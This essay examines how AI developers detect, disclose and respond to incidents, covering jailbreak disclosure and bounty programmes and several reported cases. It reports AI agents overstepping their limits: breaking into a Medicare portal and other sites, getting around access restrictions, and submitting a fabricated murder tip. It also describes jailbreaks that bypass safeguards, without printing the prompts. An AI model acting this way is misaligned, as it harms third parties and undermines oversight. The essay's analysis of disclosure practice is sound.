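Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from whoever built or ran the system. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a tagged report, and even that overstates the response rate. The database defines a response as an official, public acknowledgement by the developer or deployer, and only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another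 was Google's statement after its Gemini model produced racially diverse pictures of Nazis.

The 5 counts only companies that came forward. It is weak evidence of how many took action, and it doesn't show that companies ignored 99% of incidents. Richards and colleagues classify a comment given in reply to a journalist as an indirect acknowledgement, not an official response. Meta's admission to Reuters that it had removed the passages from its chatbot guidelines would therefore not count, although it is some of the best evidence that a press inquiry changed anything. Deleting a chatbot without saying anything would not count as a response either.

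The tagged reports are more useful for seeing which incidents draw any reaction. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known, most of them involving deepfakes, made up about 9% of all incidents but 29% of those with a tagged response. With no known company to respond, the reactions came from parents, schools, police and lawmakers. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, families organised, the police investigated and state lawmakers promised legislation. By contrast, incidents in which the same company had built and run the system made up 45% of the total but 33% of those with a tagged response.

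There is also some evidence that companies respond better to harmed organisations than to ordinary users. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay, but opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its AI products harmed an organisation. Seven of the incidents that drew a response involved a large technology company harming users of its own product. Officials or lawmakers held the company to account in three of them, in some cases under existing trading or data law. Most of the other four led to a statement or a temporary restriction. This fits the third view, but the sample is small and includes only incidents that made the news.

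In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract and classify every response reported in news articles about 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one article per entry. The model found a response in about 6,900 entries. Depending on the database, between 19.5% and 25.2% of the classified entries reported a restriction, such as withdrawing a feature or suspending a service in one country. Between 3.3% and 4.4% reported that the company had denied responsibility, refused to act or avoided the issue.

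The denominator excludes entries with no reported response. With them included, restrictions appear in roughly 14% to 18% of all entries and denials in 3%. Some of the excluded articles did not describe an AI incident, so the true rates lie between the two sets of figures.

The low rate of denial is probably misleading because, as Popchanovska and colleagues point out, journalists rarely have anything to report when a company stays silent or delays. Internal fixes such as retraining a model are also likely to go unreported, while lawsuits and regulators' orders are public and newsworthy. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 33.5% to 44.6% of the classified entries, more often than restrictions did, but this doesn't show that the law does more than companies' own decisions.

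Individual labels can also be wrong. The model labelled one entry, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer, as a restriction because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different AI tool. It missed a real restriction in both entries about the news site CNET pausing its AI-written articles after finding errors in them. Such errors may not distort the totals much, because in a blind check of 300 entries, the model agreed with each of two human annotators more closely than they agreed with each other. However, the check didn't test whether companies did what the articles said, and the labels don't distinguish announced plans from completed changes.

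A third study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026), compared 1,901 AI incidents with the documents that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

The study did not examine who found each incident first, so outsiders did not necessarily discover the other 98.3%. A company that detected a problem, fixed it and wrote about it on its own website would still be missing from the 33 if it never mentioned the problem to investors. Companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and for a company the size of Alphabet, one misleading search summary is unlikely to qualify. The sample also excludes companies that did not file with the Commission, including OpenAI, which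 was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

The 33 do show that investors and others who rely on these filings will seldom learn about an AI incident from the company responsible. Companies were also more likely to disclose the kinds of risk they were exposed to themselves. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

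### Why incident databases cannot show the press's share

Databases compiled from news reports don't measure what share of problems the media find. Because their compilers draw on news reports, nearly every incident in them reached the public through the media, and this would be true however good the companies' own detection was.

Two companies could each have 10,000 violations in a year, with the first finding 9,900 of them itself and the second finding none. If reporters wrote about 20 of the violations each company missed, the database would contain 20 incidents for each, all from the press. It would not show that the first company catches 99% of its violations and the second catches none.

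Transparency reports have the opposite flaw, since they credit the company with removals that a reporter prompted. Comparing the two doesn't help, because neither records who noticed each problem first.

The databases can't easily show whether coverage leads to action either. That would require comparing incidents that received coverage with incidents that did not, and the databases lack the latter. Comparing heavy coverage with light coverage would rely on the number of articles per incident, which Richards and colleagues warn against using. A single volunteer often collects most of the articles, and one told the researchers that they stopped when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time. A company's response can also create coverage, such as when news outlets report that it has withdrawn a chatbot.

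The Reddit study largely avoids the problem because it started from Reddit's own records, which include subreddits that no newspaper mentioned. A researcher could do something similar with Character.AI or OpenAI's GPT store by listing thousands of public bots on one day, identifying those that break the rules, and tracking which disappear and which appear in the news. It would still be hard to tell whether coverage caused a removal, because reporters pick the worst cases, which the company might have been about to remove anyway.

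### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could remove that difficulty by choosing at random which violations to report, through which channel and when. They would find several hundred public chatbots that clearly break a company's published rules and sort them into groups of four with the same type of violation and similar popularity and age. In each group, they would randomly pick one bot to report with the ordinary button, one to raise in an email to the safety team, one for a journalist to ask the press office about, and one to leave unreported. They would send the reports on random days, so that a scheduled sweep or an unrelated scandal would be as likely to fall before a report as after it. A program would check every hour whether each bot was still up.

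The three views predict different results. If internal detection accounts for nearly all removals, the company should remove the unreported bots almost as quickly as the others. The second view predicts that the press inquiries will lead to much faster removals than ordinary reports of equivalent violations. To test the third, the researchers could also send half of the journalist's examples to a regulator and have the inquiry mention this. If exposure works only when backed by legal pressure, the company should remove the other half no faster than the bots that nobody reported.

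The researchers would already know about the violations in the unreported group, so the share that the company removes without help would be a rough independent estimate of its recall, at least for violations that outsiders can find.

The smaller the effect, the more bots the experiment needs. If a company removes 10% of unreported bots within two weeks and 30% of those named in press inquiries, about 62 bots in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it removes only 15% of those named in inquiries, each group would need nearly 700 bots for the same chance.

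These numbers are valid only if every report is independent, which is the hardest condition to meet. If a journalist asks about one bot that imitates a school shooter, the company may search for all the others and delete the unreported ones too. The experiment would then show no difference between the groups, even though the inquiry had caused every removal. Researchers could assign whole categories of violation to each channel, but then they would have perhaps a dozen categories to compare instead of hundreds of bots. A press office that received 62 separate inquiries in three months would also realise that something unusual was happening.

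The experiment also has ethical limits. A journalist can't honestly ask for comment on a story that nobody intends to write, so a newsroom would have to be a real partner. Leaving a group of violations unreported is acceptable for a bot that gives gambling advice but not for one that encourages suicide. The experiment would therefore work best for minor violations, but the second view is mainly about serious ones.

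No one seems to have run such an experiment with press inquiries. The closest is the test on X with AI-made nude images, which *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites as evidence of how badly reporting systems serve victims. X suspended five of the ten accounts, all in the copyright group. If the reporting channel had made no difference, a random split of the accounts would have produced that result only about once in 252 tries. A small experiment can therefore be convincing when the effect is large, but this one compared two official forms and did not involve a journalist.

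A newsroom could run an easier version with a story it was going to publish anyway. Suppose its reporters have found 100 bots that break a company's rules. They could pick 50 at random, send only those to the press office, and track all 100. If the company removes only those 50, naming them caused the removals. If it removes all 100 within a day or two, the inquiry probably set off a wider search. Vice's reporters, who withheld their links from YouTube, could have done this by choosing at random which ones to send.

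## Whether companies fix reported jailbreaks before they are published

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can tell the developer privately and wait for a fix. If this usually works, publication adds little and gives attackers a technique they may not have known about. If developers tend to leave reported jailbreaks unfixed until an article appears, the case for publishing is much stronger.

### How coordinated disclosure works for software

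Coordinated disclosure comes from software security, where researchers normally publish once users can install a patch. Many also set a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publish when it expires even if the company has done nothing.

A publication deadline weakens the evidence that a company fixed a flaw because of the private report alone. A company that patches a flaw on day 80 of a 90-day deadline has responded to a private report, but it also knew that publication was ten days away.

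Reporting a flaw to the company before publishing it can work well for ordinary security flaws in AI products. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have exposed a company's private data. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June.

Companies also pay for reports like this through bug bounties. OpenAI reserves its top payout of $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. In 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. People generally agree that a security team should deal with a break-in like that, but there is much less agreement about who should deal with a jailbreak.

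### Why it fits AI models badly

Often, no single patch fixes a jailbreak. A developer can retrain the model or add a classifier that blocks the reported technique, but a variation may still get through, and a stricter classifier will also refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to patch than jailbreaks, and that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible. Developers also can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded to run themselves.

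A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to report such flaws to each company separately. A researcher whose jailbreak affects five companies therefore has to deal with five sets of terms, and may have to wait for the slowest company before publishing safely.

The security team may not accept the report. The same Anthropic policy covers flaws in the company's websites and computer systems, but excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with their outputs. It directs jailbreak reports to a safety address instead. Google also excluded jailbreaks from the bounty it launched for its AI products in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still wants to hear about jailbreaks, but does not think a reward programme is the right way to handle them.

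Researchers had proposed remedies before most of today's programmes existed. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a safe harbour protecting researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group that included software security specialists and lawyers, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and disclosure programmes that would accept many kinds of flaw and offer a safe harbour. It also proposed shared infrastructure to pass each report to every company it might affect, so that researchers would not have to report the same flaw to each company separately.

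### What the developers accept and pay for

When Axios published *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic was about to test one, by invitation only, with HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies. Several such programmes now exist, but they cover only a small part of what a researcher might find.

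In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as security flaws. For example, it pays for attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition favours flaws that resemble software bugs, and many jailbreaks would not meet it because they have no discrete fix.

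OpenAI does pay for one kind of jailbreak, a universal one that defeats its whole set of biosafety test questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for such a jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. The new reward is still less than a third of the top payment for a security flaw.

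Anthropic's instructions for reporting a jailbreak vary by document and by type of jailbreak. The terms of its HackerOne bounty, updated in May 2026, exclude jailbreaks and direct them to an email address. Its list of reporting channels, updated in July, gives a different address. Since July there has also been a separate HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get the model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to help with hacking.

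| Programme | Are jailbreaks in scope? | Top reward | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | No, ordinary security flaws | $172,000 | |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | No, with case-by-case exceptions | Not stated at launch | Open to the public |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks only | $50,000 | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, HackerOne bounty | No, sent to an email address | None for jailbreaks | No disclosure before written confirmation |
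| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Hacking-related jailbreaks | Not stated at launch | Reports go through HackerOne |
| Google, AI bounty | No, reported inside the product | None for jailbreaks | |

Anthropic's confidentiality terms differ from the usual practice in software security. The company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But in its bounty terms, it asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company confirms it in writing, and it sets no deadline for doing so. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each submission within three business days, though it is unclear whether this covers jailbreaks, since they are outside the programme.

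The safe harbour is also narrower than what Longpre and colleagues asked for. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith, but the promise doesn't mention account bans. Anthropic also requires reports to be "unconditional" and free of threats. Announcing a 90-day deadline is normal practice in software security, but a cautious researcher might wonder whether Anthropic would regard the deadline as a condition.

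Publishing a jailbreak can also alert the company to it. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. In May 2025, it began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had come across on social media, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* provided a form for submitting them. So Anthropic may well notice a jailbreak posted online, but criminals who read the same forums may notice it too.

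### NBC News and OpenAI, 2025

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) is a useful test because the reporters told OpenAI about the jailbreak before publishing. OpenAI had publicly invited people to submit vulnerabilities in August 2025, and NBC then sent in the results of testing one jailbreak on several OpenAI models. NBC published its article in October, and AI Incident Database's *GPT-5 mini* dates the incident to October 10. NBC has not said exactly when it wrote to OpenAI, but the company had at most about ten weeks to fix the jailbreak before publication.

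OpenAI replied that requests for help causing mass harm violate its usage policies, that it constantly refines its models, and that it regularly holds events like the one in August. NBC's account of the reply doesn't mention a fix for this jailbreak. The reporters kept their prompt secret because several of the models still appeared vulnerable.

The jailbreak's success rate varied widely between models. GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, refused all 20 harmful requests. GPT-5-mini, which took over when ChatGPT users reached their message limit, complied 49% of the time, and the older o4-mini complied 93% of the time. Two models that anyone can download answered 243 of 250 requests. The jailbreak failed on the latest models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

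GPT-5's perfect score might mean that OpenAI fixed the jailbreak after the private report, or that the jailbreak never worked on GPT-5. The sample was also small. A model that complied with 14% of requests would still refuse 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

OpenAI may not have meant its invitation to include the vulnerable models. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) opened for applications on August 25 and covered only GPT-5, the one model that resisted NBC's tests. If NBC was answering that call, none of its successful tests were eligible. But NBC doesn't name the call, and a company has reason to act when it learns its fallback model helps with weapons, whether or not the report qualifies for a prize.

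OpenAI may also not have needed NBC to find the problem. The AI Incident Database describes the prompt as "publicly documented", and if so, OpenAI's own staff could have tested it. But NBC's article says only that people have publicly documented thousands of jailbreaks, not whether this prompt was one of them.

OpenAI replied to NBC, but according to NBC's evidence, the private report had not led to a fix for several models when NBC published. No fix could have reached every existing copy of the two downloadable models. There is no documented fix after publication either, so the case doesn't show that publication worked any better than the private report.

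### Amazon and Anthropic, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

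On Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. That evening, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

Anthropic didn't think the jailbreak justified the government's directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without one. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking said none of this would have happened if, "rather than dismissing"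 the problem, Anthropic had fixed it or paused access.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

It is unclear whether Anthropic would have fixed the jailbreak without the order, because it had so little time to act on the private report. Fable 5 had been out for only two days when Jassy spoke to the White House, so Anthropic could have had the report for two days at most, compared with the 90 that a software company often gets. There is some evidence that it would not have acted on its own, since it still thought the jailbreak was minor after testing it and built the fix while its most important product was offline.

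The case is better evidence for the third view than for the second. The government acted before any press coverage of Amazon's report, and Anthropic built the fix while under a legal order. The pressure also left customers without the model for almost three weeks over a technique that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

Amazon wasn't alone in getting past the safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) drew attention to a bypass that a reader credited to Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for posting jailbreaks publicly. Anthropic said on June 30 that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then was minor, and it described a specific fix only for Amazon's, which had reached the White House. If the public bypass was a separate technique, Anthropic's account describes no specific fix for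 it.

| Case | Private report | Developer's response | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim Labs and Microsoft (security flaw) | January 2025 | Fixed in May 2025 | June 2025 |
| NBC News and OpenAI | August 2025 or later | General reply, several models apparently not fixed by publication | October 2025, without the prompt |
| Amazon and Anthropic | June 9–11, 2026 | Called it minor on June 12, new classifier by June 30 | News of the report from June 12 |
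| Public bypass of Fable 5 | None known | Called all reported jailbreaks minor, no specific fix described | June 2026 |

These cases are too few to establish a success rate, and they probably leave out the private reports that went best. For example, if a researcher wins OpenAI's biology bounty and the company fixes the model, the bounty's non-disclosure agreement may stop the researcher from telling anyone.

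### How publication changes a jailbreak's priority

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposes to use it to decide how urgently to respond to each jailbreak. Grades run from 0 to 4 and depend on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it.

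On the last factor, a technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that "is kept confidential by a trusted reporter" gets zero. So if two researchers find equally powerful jailbreaks and only one publishes, the published jailbreak can receive a higher grade and a faster response.

Grading a jailbreak higher when more people know about it makes sense as a measure of danger, because a technique known to only one trustworthy person is less urgent than one on a public forum. But it also gives researchers a reason to publish if they think the company is too slow. This incentive is limited, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is graded 0 however many people know about it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak might well have received that grade. Anthropic can also raise a grade at its discretion, so it could still prioritize a serious jailbreak that a researcher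 has kept secret.

### When publishing does less harm than waiting

Developers prefer private reports because anyone can use a published technique until it is blocked. Anthropic wants its own staff and partners to find major jailbreaks and fix them before attackers can use them. Researchers who publish worry that a company with no deadline will be slow to fix the problem, and that the public will never learn how weak the safeguards were. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told NBC that companies "can't be left to do their own homework".

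Which side is right about a particular jailbreak depends on two quantities, how much publication increases misuse and how much it speeds up the fix. Suppose that a secret jailbreak would take T days to fix, and that publishing it would cut this to t days but multiply daily misuse by k. Publication then leads to less misuse only if

k × t < T

If publication makes misuse ten times as common, a fix that would have taken 100 days has to arrive in fewer than ten for publication to reduce total misuse. A fix doesn't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so publishing the technique only adds to misuse of those copies. This calculation leaves out benefits that don't depend on the fix, such as warning other developers whose models have the same weakness.

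NBC avoided most of this harm by publishing its results without the prompt. Its article still put pressure on OpenAI by reporting that ChatGPT's fallback model was far weaker than its flagship. In the formula, k stays close to 1, so even a slightly faster fix would be worth having. But other people can't check the results without the prompt, which makes it easier for a company to dismiss the tests as unrealistic.

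Nobody seems to have published a study of how often different developers respond to reported jailbreaks, or how quickly they fix them. Without revealing any techniques, each developer could publish how many jailbreak reports it received and confirmed, and how many of those jailbreaks it fixed before anyone published them. Anthropic already publishes similar totals for appeals against account bans.

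## When the company already knew

The delay between a failure and the public hearing about it has up to three parts: the time the company takes to find the problem, the time it then takes to act or tell the people affected, and the time before anyone tells the public. Better detection shortens only the first part, so it would not have shortened every delay in the cases below.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

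In June 2026, OpenAI was training an experimental model that it never intended to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to use published statistics to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the model had trouble finding the statistics and found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia. There it ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

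The dates are unusually well documented because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives them in Australian time. The agent broke in on June 19, between about 4 and 5 a.m. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by August 12, and the company emailed Services Australia on September 10. So OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least another 29 to tell the victim.

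OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old training and evaluation runs, a search it began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the hack itself, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later. The Medicare breach counts as internal detection, but OpenAI was searching because of an incident that Hugging Face had already publicised. It might have begun the same search without the publicity.

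OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it described the problem as a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tips from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the flaw nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22. OpenAI's report waited in a queue, like ordinary users' reports to Facebook, which waited while journalists' questions went to the front.

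Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 23. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described it in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would go public first, but it had published nothing. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), is dated September 28.

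There is no sign that a journalist asked about the breach before OpenAI emailed the agency, and the public heard about it from the government. At a parliamentary inquiry on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). This strongly supports internal detection. The agency did not notice in twelve weeks that the agent had entered its server, and a reporter would have had even less information.

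Kwon said the email was late because OpenAI "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to the people affected. That is a poor excuse for delaying a private warning, though it would be a reasonable one for delaying a press release. The flaw was still there in September, and Services Australia could have started fixing it in August.

The extra time did not produce a complete account either. In the September 10 email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Kwon conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information". Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

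### More organisations than published cases

OpenAI told the inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Fortune reported that by October 16 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

Those two numbers don't show that OpenAI is hiding four-fifths of its incidents, because one case can affect many organisations and some of those may have asked for silence. But OpenAI also decides which incidents are serious enough to disclose. It said that its agents' activity on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because the access "seemed consistent with public access". Two of the other known incidents also sound fairly minor. In one, agents tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website. In the other, they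 copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without their trainers' authorisation.

It is unclear how many of the 19 cases OpenAI would have published if nobody had been asking. Hugging Face announced its own breach, and Albanese announced the Australian ones. For most of the others, no known press inquiry named the incident in advance. But by October OpenAI was answering questions from a parliament and from reporters in several countries, which gave it good reason to publish before someone else did.

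OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data. It has extended the review back to November 2025. OpenAI already had all of this material, which makes it awkward to say whether the company knew between June and August, since the evidence was in its logs but nobody had looked.

### A false murder tip

On July 18, 2026, at about 11:30 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says Anthropic had given the model the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making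 purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until September 28, when Anthropic found it in its test logs. Anthropic told the police before publishing its report on October 9.

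The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nearly all of that delay was in detection, as Anthropic took 72 of the 83 days between the tip and the report to find the tip. In the Medicare breach, by contrast, more than a third of the time before the victim heard about it came after OpenAI had recorded the incident.

Press coverage followed Anthropic's report, and no reporter seems to have asked about the tip before then. The timing suggests a less direct outside influence. Anthropic found the tip five days after Albanese's announcement, when any AI company would have wanted to know what its agents had been doing on government websites. At the Australian hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would have notified the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had by then known about the Philadelphia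 tip for eight days, and the public learned of it three days later.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers other incidents too. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

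### An incident found while preparing for an outside evaluator

On July 30, Anthropic had disclosed three more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

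That scan missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found them in August while collecting material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. METR had not reported anything, so this too counts as internal detection, although Anthropic found the incident when it did because an outsider was about to read the files.

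Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic published this result on September 9, almost three weeks before it found the murder tip. The wider search may not have included that test, or the tip may have been too minor to count as a match. A company can search hundreds of millions of records for one kind of failure and still be unaware of another.

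### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI detected conversations involving gun violence on a user's ChatGPT account and banned the account. In February 2026, that person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI employees had debated in 2025 whether to alert the police. The company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk, and it did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police until after the attack. It did so before the Journal's story appeared, so the press did not prompt that contact, but the public learned of the ban and the internal debate from the newspaper.

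OpenAI's reasons for the high threshold were uncertainty, privacy, and the distress that an unexpected police visit can cause. These are better reasons than the one it gave in Australia. Suppose a company bans 10,000 people a year for violent conversations, and ten of them would later attack someone. If it reports all 10,000, police will investigate 9,990 people who were never going to hurt anyone. If its reviewers can narrow the list to 500 people who include eight of the ten, about one report in 63 will identify a future attacker. Whether that is good enough depends on what the police do with a report, and on how many people would stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew about the practice.

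After the story, and under pressure from Canada's government, OpenAI changed how it applies the threshold. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before staff can refer the case, and OpenAI said it would have reported the 2025 account under the new approach. It also said the attacker had opened a second account, which it found only after the shooting. The policy change is grade 3 evidence for an external trigger, but the government's demands are a strong alternative to the press coverage as that trigger. The attack itself would also have given OpenAI a reason to reconsider.

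The original ban would look like a success in a transparency report, because OpenAI found a violation without outside help and removed the user. Such reports don't show whether the danger continued after a ban.

### A stalking victim's report

A lawsuit filed in California on April 9, 2026 alleges a worse failure, in which OpenAI had both its own warning and one from the victim. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) summarises the complaint. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

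According to the complaint, OpenAI flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it. The next day a human safety team reviewed the account and restored it. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. Doe says she later sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. The company allegedly acknowledged that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the account or follow up. Police arrested the man, and he faces four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

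These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and, by the day after Doe filed, that it had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts". This confirmed action followed a lawsuit, not a victim's report or an alert from the company's own software. OpenAI attributed the suspension to "current information", which could mean that the complaint contained details the company had lacked.

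If Doe's account is right, the software correctly banned the user and human reviewers were wrong to reverse the ban. Some restorations in the appeal figures that companies publish may therefore be mistakes, even though a restoration seems to show that the original ban was wrong. Doe identified the user and described the harm, as a good journalist would, but unlike the press inquiries that got chatbots deleted within days, her report came through an ordinary channel with no publication date attached.

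### Finding a problem and acting on it

The table leaves out the lawsuit because its claims are unproven and its key dates are not public.

| Case | When the company found it | When it told those affected or the police | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | By August 12, up to 54 days after the breach | September 10, at least 29 days later | Australia's prime minister |
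| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | September 28, 72 days after the tip | By October 9, at most 11 days later | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth cybersecurity incident | August, about seven months after the incident | By September 9 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Tumbler Ridge | June 2025, about eight months before the attack | After the attack | Wall Street Journal |

In none of the four incidents does a press inquiry seem to have come before the company found the problem or told the people affected. The incidents were serious and the companies found them on their own, which counts against a strong version of the view that outside exposure drives the actions that matter. But the sample is biased in the companies' favor, because an incident that a company finds and never mentions can't appear in the table. The delays here come only from cases that somebody eventually disclosed.

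The cases also weaken the opposite view, because they show how little a high rate of internal detection guarantees. Let r be a company's recall, and let a be the share of the violations it finds that it then handles properly. The share of all violations that it handles properly, leaving aside any that outsiders report, is

r × a

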